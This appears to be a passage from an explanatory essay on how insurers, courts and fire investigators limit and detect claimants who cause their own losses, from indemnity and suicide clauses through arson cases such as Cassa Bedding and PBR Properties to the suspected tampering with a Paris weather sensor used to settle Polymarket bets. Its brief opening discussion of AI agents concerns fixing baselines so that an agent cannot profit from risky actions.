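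This argument works best for a new agent that nobody depends on yet. If a robot that already has a job does nothing, its owners will replace it, so the world without its actions contains the actions of another robot. There are also several possible neutral reference points. *A Definition of Catastrophic Performance* (2026) surveys some, including an agent that takes no action, one that does no optimising, and one that always hands the decision to a human. With the smouldering straw, the agent that takes no action would let the barn burn, while the one that defers to a human might well save it if the human were awake, so whether the agent that walks past is rewarded depends on which reference point is chosen.

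A payer can at least stop the agent from later choosing whichever baseline suits it. *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) proposes charging AI agents for risky actions much as an insurer would, by comparing each action with a safe default. The default is the action that serves the same purpose with the least outside commitment. The contract fixes it in advance, so the operator can't pick a more favourable one after seeing the charge.

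## Insurance terms that remove the gain from causing a loss

Insurers face all of these difficulties when they accuse a claimant of arson, so they try not to depend on such accusations. They protect themselves mostly through terms that limit what an owner can collect. The insurer seldom needs to know who set a fire if the owner is no better off after it.

### Insurable interest and indemnity

The agent in the barn example collected 10 after a fire and lost nothing by it. Britain's *Life Assurance Act 1774* makes such a contract void. According to its preamble, insurance without a stake in the outcome had introduced "a mischievous kind of gaming". Under section 1, whoever benefits from the contract must have an *insurable interest*, which in practice means that they stand to lose if the event happens. The Act does not cover insurance on ships or goods.

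A stake alone would not be enough. Someone who keeps a cart worth 1 in the barn has an interest in it, but with a promise of 10 they would still gain 10 − 1 − 1 = 8 by burning the barn. Section 3 of the Act therefore limits the payment to the value of the interest. In property insurance, this principle is called *indemnity*, and it means that the insurer covers the loss and no more. Molk's (2018) study of American home insurance, *Playing with Fire?*, gives the example of a $100,000 house insured for $1 million. If it burns down, the owner gets $100,000.

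Suppose now that the agent owns the barn, which is worth 10 to it. As before, a fire starts by itself with probability 0.1, starting one costs 1 and preventing one costs 0.5. The table leaves out the insurance premium because the agent pays that whatever it does afterwards.

| What the insurer pays after a fire | Start a fire | Wait | Prevent a fire |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing (no insurance) | −11 | −1 | −0.5 |
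| 10, the whole loss | −1 | 0 | −0.5 |
| 8, after a deductible of 2 | −3 | −0.2 | −0.5 |
| 4, after a deductible of 6 | −7 | −0.6 | −0.5 |
| 15, half as much again as the loss | 4 | 0.5 | −0.5 |

If the insurer pays P and the owner loses L, starting a fire yields P − L − 1 and waiting yields 0.1 × (P − L). Arson is the better choice only when P exceeds L by more than about 1.11. Under exact indemnity, P equals L, so an owner who burns the barn recovers its value but loses the 1 that the arson cost. Enough over-insurance brings the motive back, as the bottom row shows.

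Indemnity also reduces how often the insurer has to prove arson. Keep the same numbers, and suppose an arsonist's only penalty is to lose the claim. To deter the original agent, who would collect 10 and lose nothing, the insurer has to prove arson in at least 80% of cases. To deter an owner who would collect 15 for a barn worth 10, it has to do so in at least 23%. If the owner would collect exactly 10 for that barn, the insurer doesn't need to prove arson at all.

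This depends on correctly measuring the barn's value to its owner. Most American home insurance pays for rebuilding at today's prices. If the barn has aged until it is worth only 6, and a new one would be worth 10, burning it gains the owner 10 − 6 − 1 = 3. Contracts reduce the temptation by paying the full rebuilding cost only to owners who rebuild, while others get that cost less depreciation. But Molk points out that an owner could still rebuild, sell the new house and buy an older one.

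Even if the insured sum is fair when the parties sign, a slump can also make a ship worth far less than that to its owner. According to *Wilful misconduct of the assured and his servants in marine insurance*, a thesis on English law, many shipowners in the 1920s, 1930s and 1970s had their ships scuttled, or agreed to it, to escape financial ruin.

### Deliberate losses

For cases like these, insurers keep an exclusion based on cause. Under section 55 of the *Marine Insurance Act 1906*, the insurer is not liable for a loss "attributable to the wilful misconduct of the assured", meaning the policyholder. American home insurance similarly excludes losses that the owner causes intentionally. If the insurer can prove arson, the exclusion lowers the payoff from arson in the bottom row of the table from 4 to −11.

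Section 55 treats the crew differently. Unless the contract provides otherwise, the insurer must pay for a loss that an insured peril, such as a storm, proximately caused, even if a careful and honest captain and crew would have avoided it. The Act therefore expressly excludes the but-for test for the crew's conduct. It also covers the case of the agent who hires a neighbour to burn the barn, because an owner who arranges or consents to the sinking is guilty of wilful misconduct even if someone else opens the valves, but an owner whose captain sinks the ship without the owner's knowledge can still collect.

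Insurers usually also require a loss to be accidental, which rules out losses that are bound to happen as well as those the owner intends. The 1906 Act excludes ordinary wear and tear and damage by rats or vermin, unless the contract says otherwise. American home insurance excludes gradual collapse and damage by birds, insects and rodents. An owner who claims for a barn that is certain to rot isn't cheating, but an insurer would have to charge 10 for a promise to pay 10. The accident requirement and the exclusion for wilful misconduct both stop an arsonist from collecting, and they differ mainly in who has to prove what.

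### Why insurers cover carelessness

Insurers would refuse far more claims under "pay unless caused" than they do now. Suppose eight in ten barn fires would not have happened without a slip by the owner, such as leaving a lamp burning or putting off a wiring repair. Cover for every fire is worth 0.1 × 10 = 1 a season. Excluding every fire to which the owner contributed would reduce that to 0.02 × 10 = 0.2, and the owner would bear the other 0.8 of the risk. The insurer would also have a reason to look for a slip behind every claim. People buy insurance partly because they know they will sometimes be careless, and Molk notes that insurers could not refuse all such claims without "gutting" the product.

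An insurer can also price carelessness. An owner with full cover stops spending 0.5 on prevention, so the chance of a fire is 0.1 and the insurer can charge 1. This is wasteful, because the owner could have avoided an expected loss of 1 for half as much, but the premium still covers the expected loss. If the owner intends to burn the barn, the chance of a fire is 1, and no premium below 10 would cover the expected loss.

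A *deductible*, the part of each loss that the owner bears, restores some of the reason to take care. The deductible of 2 in the table is too small. Prevention costs 0.5 and saves the owner the deductible one time in ten, so the deductible has to exceed 5, half the value of the barn. If prevention cost only 0.1, any deductible over 1 would be enough. With *co-payment*, the owner bears a percentage of the loss instead of a fixed sum, and the calculation is the same for a total loss.

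Real deductibles are usually much smaller. Molk puts the typical figure for American homes at $500 or $1,000, and cites a study in which only 1.6% of households had chosen more than $1,000. On a $100,000 house, a $1,000 deductible corresponds to 0.1 in the barn example, which would justify spending 0.01 on prevention. Deductibles of this size encourage people to prevent small losses but give them little reason to prevent large ones. Insurers also raise premiums after a claim, which works like a further deductible, but many owners seem not to know this.

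Insurers specifically exclude some kinds of carelessness. American home insurance typically won't pay for damage from frozen pipes or for thefts from a house that has long stood empty. It does pay when the owner has left the front door unlocked or never replaced the battery in the smoke alarm. An owner could prevent most of the excluded losses with little effort, and an insurer can recognise a burst pipe or an empty house without asking what the owner was thinking.

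It isn't clear that refusing claims makes people more careful. Yörük, Sabia and colleagues (2025), in *Health Insurance Protections and Ex Ante Moral Hazard in Risky Health Behaviors*, studied laws that restrict health insurers' ability to refuse alcohol-related claims. The researchers found no support for the prediction that weakening the threat of refusal would increase drinking, and some evidence that drinking, drunk driving and arrests fell. They suggest that doctors may be more willing to refer patients for treatment when doing so doesn't cost the patient or the hospital money.

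### A loss already under way

Full cover also removes the owner's financial reason to fight a fire. Suppose the barn, worth 10, is on fire, and the owner could save 6 of that value by spending 0.5 on pumping water. The insurer would pay 4 if the owner pumps and 10 if the owner does nothing. Both payouts cover the fire damage in full, so pumping leaves the owner 0.5 worse off.

The *Marine Insurance Act 1906* requires the insured to take reasonable measures to avert or minimise a loss. If the insurer can refuse to pay for the 6 that the owner could have saved, an owner who just watches loses 6. Marine contracts commonly also repay the reasonable cost of the rescue, in which case pumping costs the owner nothing. Somebody must still judge what was reasonable, but that question is narrower than whether the owner could have prevented the fire in the first place, because the danger was already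 visible and the investigator only has to find out what the owner did about it.

### Insurance on lives

Indemnity helps little with life insurance, because a life has no market price that could limit the payment. Insurers and courts therefore rely more on rules about who can collect and when.

One such rule prevents killers from profiting. In *Riggs v. Palmer* (1889), New York's highest court refused to let a grandson inherit from the grandfather he had poisoned, although the will was valid and no statute excluded murderers. English judges applied the same principle to insurance in 1892, after a jury had convicted Florence Maybrick of murdering her husband. She could not collect on the insurance he had taken out for her benefit, but the insurer still had to pay his estate. The rule removes the killer's gain without giving the insurer a windfall, but anyone content to see the money go to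 the next in line still has a motive to kill.

Under a suicide clause, a life insurer does not pay if the insured person dies by suicide within an initial period, usually one to three years. After that, it pays as it would for any other death. The British insurer Legal & General has a one-year clause, and its *Does Life Insurance Cover Suicide?* gives the purpose as reducing the financial incentive. The insurer still has to determine whether a death in the first year was suicide, but later claims don't depend on this. The clause also rests on the hope that many crises will pass before the period ends.

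The timing of suicides does seem to respond to the date the exclusion ends. A 2014 review by Gen Re, a company that insures insurers, reports Society of Actuaries data in which suicides among insured Americans rose fourfold at the end of the exclusion, typically after two years. *Suicide Facts and Prevention* (2016), by RGA, another such company, also found a sharp rise in the United States, largest in the first month after the period ended.

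The pattern in Hong Kong is less sharp. In *A study on the effect of exclusion period on the suicidal risk*, Yip and Chen (2014) examined 106 suicides among customers of one large insurer with a 12-month exclusion. They concluded that the risk was greater after the exclusion ended, but claims were most concentrated around day 1,039, nearly two years later. The average payout was HK$665,800 for suicides and HK$497,700 for other deaths.

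These findings have several possible explanations. Some people may buy insurance because they are already at risk, and the money may influence others who bought it for ordinary reasons. Insurers also screen applicants' health, which should make early deaths of any kind less common, and their records may miss deaths for which nobody could claim. But the effect of screening would fade gradually, so it can't easily explain a jump within a month of a date that matters only because of the contract. The jump is decent evidence that the clause affects the timing of deaths, but weaker evidence that it prevents them, because the clause may only have delayed some of the later ones.

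Some suicides may also be recorded under another cause. Gen Re reports a higher rate of accidental death among insured Americans during the exclusion period, which it attributes partly to disguised suicides. Data from Australia, where the exclusion lasts 13 months, show no such rise. Money is only part of the explanation for suicide among insured people. RGA notes that more than 90% of people who die by suicide have an underlying mental illness, and that insured people generally have a lower suicide rate than the whole population.

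Insurers have nevertheless lengthened the exclusion in some places. Japanese insurers had extended it from one year to three by 2005, and the Hong Kong insurer Bowtie extended it from one year to two for contracts issued from September 13, 2024. Gen Re warns that longer periods may lead to more disguised deaths and more distress for families. It suggests an alternative closer to indemnity: paying during the exclusion period but capping the payout, for instance at $500,000 or 75% of the sum insured, whichever is lower.

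### Laws that require insurers to overpay

Eighteen American states make an exception to indemnity for some house fires. Their *valued policy laws*, the first of which dates from 1874, require an insurer to pay the full sum insured when a fire destroys a home, even if the home was worth less. Molk cites a Wisconsin case in which the insurance was $80,000 and the loss was $25,000. At the same ratio, the barn in our example would be worth 10 but insured for 32, and arson would yield 21.

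Supporters of the laws thought it unfair for insurers to collect premiums on cover that would never pay out, and they also hoped to prevent arson. According to Property Insurance Coverage Law's *Applications and Complications* (2025), insurers had been overvaluing property, which people believed encouraged arson for profit, and the laws gave insurers a reason to inspect property before covering it. Critics predicted that the laws would encourage arson. Ohio's superintendent of insurance said that his state's law gave every ill-disposed person the "temptation to over-insure and then burn his property".

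Molk tested the critics' prediction on 4.1 million home insurance claims from 2002 to 2011. He compared states with and without the laws, controlling for house prices, building costs, unemployment, rainfall and other factors. The odds that a claim was for fire, rather than burglary, theft or vandalism, were 16% to 17% *lower* in states with the laws.

A second test came in May 2008, when Louisiana's Supreme Court unexpectedly held that the state's law applied only to "fire insurance" and not to the broader home insurance that most owners have. Removing the chance of overpayment should have made fires less common, but the odds that a claim was for fire rose by 23%, 25% or 54% relative to other states, depending on which states Molk used for comparison.

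Both tests measure fire's share of claims, which also rises when thefts fall. Molk's estimate that the laws prevent about $250 million of damage a year assumes that a smaller share means fewer fires. His data also don't include the size of each loss, so they mix kitchen fires and smoke damage with the total losses the laws apply to. An increase in arson of over-insured homes could be hard to see among the ordinary claims.

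Molk favors the explanation that insurers in these states take more care not to over-insure. Owners elsewhere may wrongly believe they would collect the full sum, so they think they have more to gain from a fire, even though the law lets them gain less. In two of his four main models, fire claims were more common after house prices fell. This fits his explanation because falling prices make owners feel over-insured, even though most of the fall is in the value of the land, which insurance doesn't cover.

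But Molk had no data on how much coverage insurers actually sold. The timing in Louisiana also does not fit his explanation well, because the odds rose soon after the ruling, and insurers would presumably have needed time to sell larger policies and owners time to react to them. Still, the results count against the prediction that these laws cause a wave of arson. We can learn less from them about owners who know they would profit from a fire, since Molk found little evidence that people know whether such a law covers them.

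## How insurers prove that a claimant caused the loss

Policy terms leave most owners with nothing to gain from a fire, but some could still profit. If an insurer believes the owner burned the property, it can refuse the claim. The owner can then sue, and the insurer has to prove its accusation in court.

### From claim to accusation

In *Kerkowich v. Wawanesa Mutual Insurance Co.* (2005), as summarised by the law firm Harper Grey, Manitoba's Court of Appeal confirmed that the owner only has to show that fire caused the loss. The burden of proof then moves to the insurer. If nobody saw who lit the fire, the insurer has to show that it was *incendiary* (set on purpose), that the owner had an opportunity to set it or have it set, and that the owner had a motive.

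Kerkowich argued that the insurer also had to rule out every other origin, including spontaneous combustion. He had called no expert to support that idea, and the court held that a theoretical possibility without evidence did not defeat the insurer's case.

Insurers use standard warning signs to decide which claims to investigate. *Burning Down the House* (Boswall and Dixon, 2014), a guide by two Canadian lawyers, lists nearly 30. Some suggest that somebody set the fire, such as several separate fires or paper spread around the rooms. Others point towards the owner, such as a recent increase in cover, a failed attempt to sell, or family belongings removed from the house just before the fire. But people with debts and unsold houses have accidental fires too, and Boswall and Dixon warn that suspicion alone won't win the case.

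### How sure the court has to be

In most civil cases, a party has to show that its account is more likely true than not. Courts differ over whether an insurer that alleges arson needs stronger proof, because arson is also a crime.

Louisiana keeps the ordinary standard of proof but is strict about circumstantial evidence. In *Sumrall v. Providence Washington Ins. Co.* (1952), the state's Supreme Court said that such evidence should leave "no other reasonable hypothesis" than that the owner was responsible. Sumrall's truck caught fire behind his unfinished house on a Friday night. His father's house across the street burned down that Sunday, and Sumrall's house burned down on Tuesday. Before the last fire, an investigator found wood shavings all over the floors of Sumrall's house and cans of turpentine, and thought the house was "loaded to go". Sumrall had heavy debts. He blamed enemies of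 the housing development, but he had neither called the police nor cleared away the shavings.

The trial judge thought someone else might have been responsible for the fire. The Supreme Court reversed his decision, reasoning that a motive and a deliberate fire are enough to prove the owner caused the loss if the owner has no believable answer.

Linking the owner to a fire can be harder than showing that somebody set it. In *Rist v. Commercial Union Ins. Co* (1979), Rist had failed to sell an empty house for $10,000 and had insured it for the same sum less than three months before it burned. He swore that the fire had destroyed his new furniture and appliances, but investigators found the new washing machine at his girlfriend's house. A trial court and an appeal court still found that the insurer had proved the fire was deliberate but not that Rist was responsible. Louisiana's Supreme Court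 agreed to review the case and called his responsibility the "closer question".

New York requires insurers to prove arson by "clear and convincing evidence", but only at trial. This standard is stricter than the ordinary civil one and less strict than the criminal one. In *Morley Maples, Inc. v Dryden Mut. Ins. Co* (2015), a restaurant company asked the court to reject the arson defence without a trial. To defeat that request, the insurer had to show only that the fire *may* have been arson and that the owner *may* have had a motive. An insurer with a fairly weak case can therefore make an owner wait for a trial.

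Canadian courts used to demand more proof for more serious accusations, but in 2008 their Supreme Court held that there is only one civil standard. Boswall and Dixon still describe the courts as "notoriously reluctant" to accept that an owner committed arson. Australian courts also have one civil standard, but under a principle from *Briginshaw v Briginshaw* (1938), a judge should not make a grave finding on vague or indirect evidence. The usual justification is that most people don't commit fraud, so arson by the owner is unlikely to begin with and it takes stronger evidence to make it probable.

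The order in which a judge considers the evidence also matters. Suppose there is a 70% chance that somebody set the fire, and a 70% chance that it was the owner if somebody did. A judge who applied the civil standard to each question separately would find for the insurer on both, although the chance that the owner set the fire is only 0.7 × 0.7 = 49%. Australian judges avoid this mistake by applying the standard once, at the end, to all the evidence together. Boswall and Dixon report that some Canadian decisions instead suggest that the court shouldn't consider motive until it is satisfied that the fire was deliberate. That protects owners who merely had a motive, but it ignores relevant evidence, because a fire is more likely to be deliberate if somebody stood to gain from it.

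### A factory fire in Brisbane

The Supreme Court of Queensland's *Cassa Bedding Pty Ltd v Insurance Australia Ltd* (2022) shows how an insurer can build a case that a claimant caused the loss. In August 2015, a fire destroyed a mattress company's factory and everything in it. The insurer refused the claim and accused the company's sole director, who had been alone in the building for about three hours, of setting the fire. He denied it and nobody faced criminal charges, and the company sued the insurer.

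The most important evidence came from cameras and telephones, whose times the judge adjusted to match. A neighbour's camera recorded the director's car driving past a rubbish skip outside the factory with its headlights off. The rest followed quickly:

| Time after the car first appeared | Evidence |
|---|---|
| 24 seconds | The camera records the first glow of a fire near the skip |
| 36 seconds | The director switches his headlights off again as he approaches a railway station with cameras |
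| 2 minutes 20 seconds | A passer-by tells the emergency operator that the building is "fully on fire" |
| 3 minutes 27 seconds | A witness photographs a fire that has already spread throughout the factory |

The company suggested that the fire had started in the skip, perhaps lit by a cigarette or a passing stranger, and spread inside. The fire experts, including the company's own, came to believe that there had been too little time for that, so somebody must have lit a second fire inside at about the same time. The sudden, bright glow from wet rubbish also suggested that several litres of petrol had been used, although tests of the debris found no trace of it.

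The director told a fire officer that he had left at 8:00 pm, nearly an hour and a half before he did. At trial, he said he had lost track of time and had switched his lights on and off to investigate a dashboard warning light. The judge believed neither explanation, but he didn't treat the lies as enough to prove arson. He set the director's account aside and asked whether the remaining facts proved it.

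To show a motive, the insurer argued that the business was short of capital, that a customer responsible for a quarter of its sales was close to collapse, and that the policy could pay about $7.6 million. The company replied that it was growing, had just paid creditors more than $160,000, and had an order worth $159,854 ready to ship on the Monday. The policy also paid for the old equipment only if the company replaced it. The judge found that the evidence proved neither a motive nor the absence of one. He added that claiming on the policy was not by itself evidence that the director lit the fire, since an innocent owner would have claimed too.

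The judge still found that the director had set the fires, and dismissed the claim. He wrote that motive and opportunity "can never be determinative", especially if little else connects the owner with the fire. Here the other evidence was strong enough to make up for the missing motive. The company appealed.

This is closer to *Sumrall* than it may seem. The Louisiana court let the insurer use motive to complete its case after it had proved that the fire was deliberate. The Queensland judge warned against using motive and opportunity in place of evidence about the fire and who lit it.

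### When nobody can say how the fire started

The same court went further in *PBR Properties Pty Ltd v Chubb Insurance Australia Limited* (2026). A fire destroyed a country house while the businessman behind the company that owned it was alone there. The experts couldn't say where or how the fire had started, and the judge accepted that they had not ruled out three innocent causes, all involving faulty or damaged electrics. According to Insurance News, the company argued that the insurer had to rule out such causes to prove its case.

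The judge disagreed because of what the man had done before and after the fire. He was in desperate financial trouble, and the policy covered the buildings for slightly more than the likely sale price of the whole property. Mondaq's *When expert evidence isn't determinative, can you still prove fraud by arson* reports that he had also bought 80 litres of isopropanol, a flammable floor cleaner. In his emergency call he described flames that he left out of later accounts. Dinnie and Kapelus (2026), in *Proving arson in fire insurance claims*, quote the judge on a text message in which the man asked his wife to destroy a photograph showing a container of the liquid.

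If the chance of arson were 30% on the physical evidence alone, and a guilty man were ten times as likely as an innocent one to send that message, the message would raise the chance to about 81%. The judge did no such calculation, but it shows how conduct after a fire can settle a question that the physical evidence leaves open. This reasoning is risky because it depends on judging how innocent people behave under suspicion. The judge considered panic as an explanation for the changing accounts and rejected it. He also rejected some of the insurer's weaker points, including its suggestion that the man had stacked outdoor furniture in the hallway as fuel. Two witnesses had seen that the verandas had been hosed down, which gave an innocent reason for moving the furniture indoors.

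Some Canadian courts have refused to take this step. Boswall and Dixon describe a fire at a failing restaurant whose owner, according to the judge, had a strong financial motive and an opportunity to set it. The owner's expert blamed a bin containing grease and cigarette butts. The insurer couldn't prove that anyone had used an accelerant, a liquid that helps a fire spread, and the judge declined to find that the fire was deliberate.

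New York's courts accepted weaker physical evidence in *Maier v. Allstate Insurance*. A dog trained to detect flammable liquids had reacted in an upstairs hallway, but a laboratory found no accelerant in the remains of a mattress. The insurer's investigator said he had expected a negative result because the fire or the firefighters' water would have removed the liquid. That may be right, but a negative result should count at least slightly against arson if a positive one would have supported it. The insurer also had evidence that the house was empty and locked, that the owner had left less than 90 minutes before the fire, and that he would have gained more from a fire than from a sale.

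A shipowner has a harder first step, because the owner must prove that an insured peril sank the ship, not just that it sank. The *Popi M* sank in calm water off Algeria in 1976 after a hole opened in its side. Its owners suggested that a submarine had hit it, while the insurers blamed wear and tear. The trial judge thought a submarine very unlikely but preferred that explanation to the insurers', so he found for the owners. In 1985 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, reversed his decision. It held that a judge who finds every explanation improbable can conclude that the cause is unknown instead of choosing the least improbable one. The party with the burden of proof then loses. That party was the owners in this case, but after an unexplained house fire it is normally the insurer.

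### Which of several causes counts

Even when everyone agrees on the facts, a loss may have several causes. Courts decide insurance claims by the *proximate cause*, which despite its name doesn't have to be the last one. In a leading English case from 1918, a torpedo hit a ship that then reached harbour, where it sank after days of rough weather and repeated grounding. The insurance covered perils of the sea but excluded acts of war. The House of Lords held that the torpedo was the proximate cause because the ship had never escaped the danger the torpedo created, so the insurers did not have to pay.

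Sometimes two causes are about equally important. In *Wayne Tank* (1973), a factory burned down because a supplier had installed unsuitable heating equipment and somebody had left it switched on overnight. The supplier's liability policy excluded damage caused by the condition of goods the supplier provided, but not damage caused by carelessness. England's Court of Appeal considered the faulty equipment the main cause, but said the exclusion would have applied even if the two causes had been equal. By the same reasoning, if a barn owner drops a match just as lightning strikes, the insurer could refuse to pay, whereas the but-for test would let the owner collect.

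Britain's Supreme Court declined to require the but-for test in a 2021 ruling on business losses during the COVID-19 pandemic. Some policies covered the effects of a disease that occurred within a certain distance of the business. Insurers argued that cases elsewhere would have led the government to close the business anyway. The court compared this to 20 people pushing a bus over a cliff when 13 or 14 would have been enough. No single push was necessary, but it still seems right to call each one a cause. The court therefore treated every case as an equally effective cause of the restrictions.

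That reasoning helped the policyholders, but a similar argument would stop two arsonists with a pact from each pointing to the other's match.

### Accidents, intentions and accomplices

Proving that an owner started a fire doesn't prove that the owner meant to cause a loss. An owner who burns rubbish too close to the barn has caused the fire, but a policy normally covers that kind of carelessness. Courts therefore have to decide what the owner intended, usually without an admission.

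Insurers can infer from an owner's actions that the owner caused the loss. In *Work v. IAG New Zealand Ltd* (2025), the claimant said that the fire was an accident and that he had wanted to surprise his family with a light that seemed to come on by itself. The trial judge concluded that the claimant had made this up to explain what the insurer's investigators had found. On appeal, the claimant tried to dispute the investigators' interpretation of the fire residue, but the court said he should have done so at trial.

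American courts often ask what the owner actually intended, but they may infer an intention to cause harm from the act itself if harm was practically certain to follow. A court can therefore find that an owner who poured petrol through a house and lit it intended the damage, even if the owner claims to have expected only a small fire.

The inference is weaker if the owner may not have known what they were doing. Boswall and Dixon describe a Saskatchewan man who had been drinking at home when a fire started. Investigators found a petroleum solvent where the fire began, but he couldn't remember what had happened. The court ruled for him because the insurer had no evidence against the possibility that he had set the fire accidentally while drunk.

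An owner can also have somebody else light the fire. The Cassa Bedding policy excluded another person's deliberate act if the policyholder knew of it, consented to it and could have prevented it. The insurer has to prove an agreement that both people have reason to hide. In *Morley Maples*, the insurer accused the husband of the restaurant company's only shareholder. Security footage showed somebody sliding along a wall, entering with a key and leaving moments before smoke appeared. The footage could help identify the arsonist but couldn't show whether the shareholder knew. The court noted that only she was in a position to know that, which was one reason it allowed the case to go to trial.

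Suspicious circumstances may not be enough to prove arson, as another case in Boswall and Dixon's guide shows. A family with money problems went away overnight, taking several boxes, a table and chairs, and left a friend to look after the house. The friend said he woke up cold in the night and used gasoline to light the fireplace, causing an explosion. Investigators also detected gasoline in a closet and on the comforter he had been sleeping on, and he had escaped with his boots laced up. The court accepted that the fire was an accident.

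Circumstantial evidence was enough to show that the owner of the tanker *Brillante Virtuoso* was behind its loss. In July 2011, armed men boarded the ship off Aden, and a fire then destroyed its engine room. The bank that had lent money against the ship claimed on the war-risks insurance. In 2019 England's High Court found that the men were not pirates and that the owner had arranged a fake attack to collect the insurance, so the bank's claim failed. The judge concluded that the master and chief engineer had helped, which they had little reason to do unless the owner wanted the ship destroyed. The owner's financial difficulties gave him a motive.

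### Finding where a fire started

To learn what started a fire, investigators first need to know where it started. OpenCasebook, summarising a 2017 report by the American Association for the Advancement of Science, notes that investigators who get the place wrong generally get the cause wrong too. Finding the place is fairly simple for a small fire but much harder after *flashover*, when a room becomes so hot that everything burnable in it catches fire. From then on, the fire burns most fiercely where air gets in, which may be far from where it began.

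Carman's *Improving the Understanding of Post-Flashover Fire Behavior* describes a blind test that American federal investigators ran in 2005. They furnished two identical rooms, set a fire in a different place in each, and let both burn for about two minutes after flashover. They then asked 53 fire investigators which quarter of each room the fire had started in. Only three (5.7%) were right about each room, and they were not the same three. Random guessing would have produced about 13 correct answers per room, so the burn patterns had misled the investigators. Instructors at a federal training course for experienced investigators recalled success rates below 10% on a similar exercise, though they kept no written records.

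These tests understate what investigators can do in a real case, because the participants had only a brief look, couldn't move the debris and had no witnesses to interview. Results also vary between tests. CSIDDS's *AAAS, a very broad science group, looks at arson investigators* (2017) quotes a passage about another study in which 13 of 53 investigators chose the right quarter, which is better than 5.7% but no better than guessing.

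Tinsley and Gorbett (2012), in *Fire Investigation Origin Determination Survey*, gave 586 people working in the field photographs and a plan of a burned room, then added measurements of how deeply the fire had damaged the walls and furniture. They reported that 73.8% found the area of origin without the measurements and 77.7% with them, but they counted either of two neighbouring grid squares as correct. The fire had started under an end table in one square, while the sofa in the other looked like the origin in the photographs. Only 23.9% chose the true square at first. The measurements should have raised that share, but it fell to 19.3%. Meanwhile, the proportion of people who said they were 100% confident rose from 18.0% to 28.4%.

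An error of one square may not matter if an investigator then searches the whole corner, but it could matter a great deal if the investigator has to choose between a faulty lamp on the table and a cigarette on the sofa as the cause. The participants also worked only from a screen, which makes the test harder than a visit to the scene.

Some mistakes come from outdated beliefs. Investigators used to treat many burned patches on floors as evidence of poured liquid, but Carman explains that heat radiating down from hot gases under the ceiling can produce them. In Tinsley and Gorbett's survey, 12.6% of participants identified a "pour pattern" in a photograph that contained none, and 25.9% reported "shiny char", another discredited sign of arson.

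The profession has tried to correct this through two documents from the National Fire Protection Association: NFPA 921, a guide to investigating fires, and NFPA 1033, which sets out the qualifications investigators need. In the survey, 73.6% of participants regarded NFPA 921 as authoritative, and 76.9% regarded NFPA 1033 as authoritative. OSAC (2025), the American body that reviews forensic standards, added both to its registry in September 2022. NFPA 921 warns against *negative corpus*, in which an investigator rules out the accidental causes and declares arson without positive evidence of it. The company's expert raised that objection in *Cassa Bedding*, but didn't persist with it after the photographs and timings emerged.

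Even with better standards, courts don't know how often investigators are right. In 2020, OSAC listed the need to measure the uncertainty and repeatability of current methods for finding a fire's origin and cause. NFPA Journal (2022) described a 16-point research agenda and quoted an expert who called origin determination the least researched part of the work. The tests also suggest that *Cassa Bedding* deserves more trust than *Maier*. In *Cassa Bedding*, the main evidence was a record of how quickly the fire grew, so the judge didn't need anyone to work backwards from burn marks. *Maier* depended more on traces left after the fire.

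### Honest claimants refused and arsonists paid

Nobody knows how often insurers wrongly refuse honest owners or pay arsonists, because counting the mistakes would require knowing who lit the fires. Court decisions are a poor sample, since they leave out claims that insurers never questioned and owners who gave up or settled. But both mistakes can clearly happen. In a study of wrongful convictions, the Arson Research Project (2014) reviewed 27 cases to explain how investigators mistake accidental or unexplained fires for arson. Civil courts require less proof than criminal courts, so similar mistakes could more easily cause an honest owner to lose an insurance claim.

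Scearce (1979), in *Avoiding Liability in an Arson Case*, warned insurers that jurors may hesitate to call a claimant a criminal. He suggested an alternative defence, that the owner dishonestly overstated the loss. An insurer can use this defence without proving who lit the fire, but it doesn't work against an arsonist who claims the right amount.

Even if insurers wrongly refuse only a small share of honest claims, those claims can make up a large share of all refusals. Suppose owners lit 50 of 1,000 fires, and insurers refuse 30 of those 50 claims and pay the other 20. If they also refuse 2% of the 950 honest claims, then 19 of the 49 owners they refuse are honest, or nearly two in five.

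Refusing honest claims does much less to encourage arson than paying arsonists does. If losing the claim is the only penalty, the insurer has to prove arson in about 23% of cases to deter the owner who has insured a barn worth 10 for 15, as before. If insurers also refused a fifth of honest claims, that figure would rise only to about 25%. The rise is small because an owner who waits has a fire, and so a claim to lose, only one season in ten, while an arsonist risks refusal every time. An insurer concerned only with deterrence could therefore accept a great many mistaken refusals, but honest owners would then be paying for cover that fails in a fifth of fires. A demanding standard of proof protects them, though it also lets some arsonists collect.

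A court win can come too late to repair a mistaken refusal. Cassa Bedding went out of business in February 2016, the month its insurer refused to pay, and the judge ruled almost six years later. In *PBR Properties*, the house burned in December 2016 and the judgment came in March 2026. If either insurer had been wrong, the owner would have waited that long for the money to rebuild.

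## Bets and forecasts by people who can affect the event

An insurer that suspects arson can refuse to pay and defend its refusal in court. Many other contracts pay as soon as an agreed source records the event, whatever the cause. Prediction-market bets, some crop insurance and some financial derivatives work this way. Most of these contracts don't require an insurable interest, so people can stake money on an event that would cause them no loss.

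### The thermometer at Charles de Gaulle airport

Polymarket is a prediction market, a site where people trade contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. In April 2026 it offered contracts on each day's highest temperature in Paris. It settled them using an automatic weather station at Charles de Gaulle airport. According to Insurance Journal's *France Probes Weather Data Tampering After Surge in Polymarket Bets* (2026), the station's readings jumped by 4°C on the evening of April 6 and by 5°C on the evening of April 15, and each jump set the day's high. On April 15 the reading had peaked at 18.8°C and fallen to 16.9°C when it rose to 21.9°C within 12 minutes. Bets on the two days totaled about $1.4 million, and each day drew more than double the usual amount.

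Some traders profited from the temperature jumps. NPR's *French police probe suspected weather device tampering after odd Polymarket bet* (2026) reports that one trader made a profit of $21,398 by betting $119 that the temperature would pass 18°C on April 15. The odds implied about a 0.6% chance of that happening. The bet was 20 times the trader's typical wager, and the trader later deleted the account. *France investigates suspected tampering with weather sensors after Polymarket bets*, by Kennedy, Courbebaisse and Baudier Kim, describes a $14,000 win on the April 6 reading.

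There is good evidence that something happened to the sensor. Météo-France, the national weather service, told DL News that it had based its complaint to the airport police on "physical findings" on one of its instruments and on its analysis of the data. An analytics firm cited by NPR found that no other station in the area recorded the April 15 spike. But this evidence doesn't show who was responsible, and a winning bet doesn't prove that the winner touched the sensor. The hairdryer mentioned in many accounts was a guess from online forums.

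The Paris prosecutor's cybercrime unit opened an investigation on May 4. In July, the French gambling regulator, ANJ, still wrote only that weather sensors "may have been hacked" (*Promotion of illegal gambling services*, 2026). It had just ordered internet providers to block Polymarket for promoting illegal gambling, but it made no finding about who, if anyone, had tampered with the sensors.

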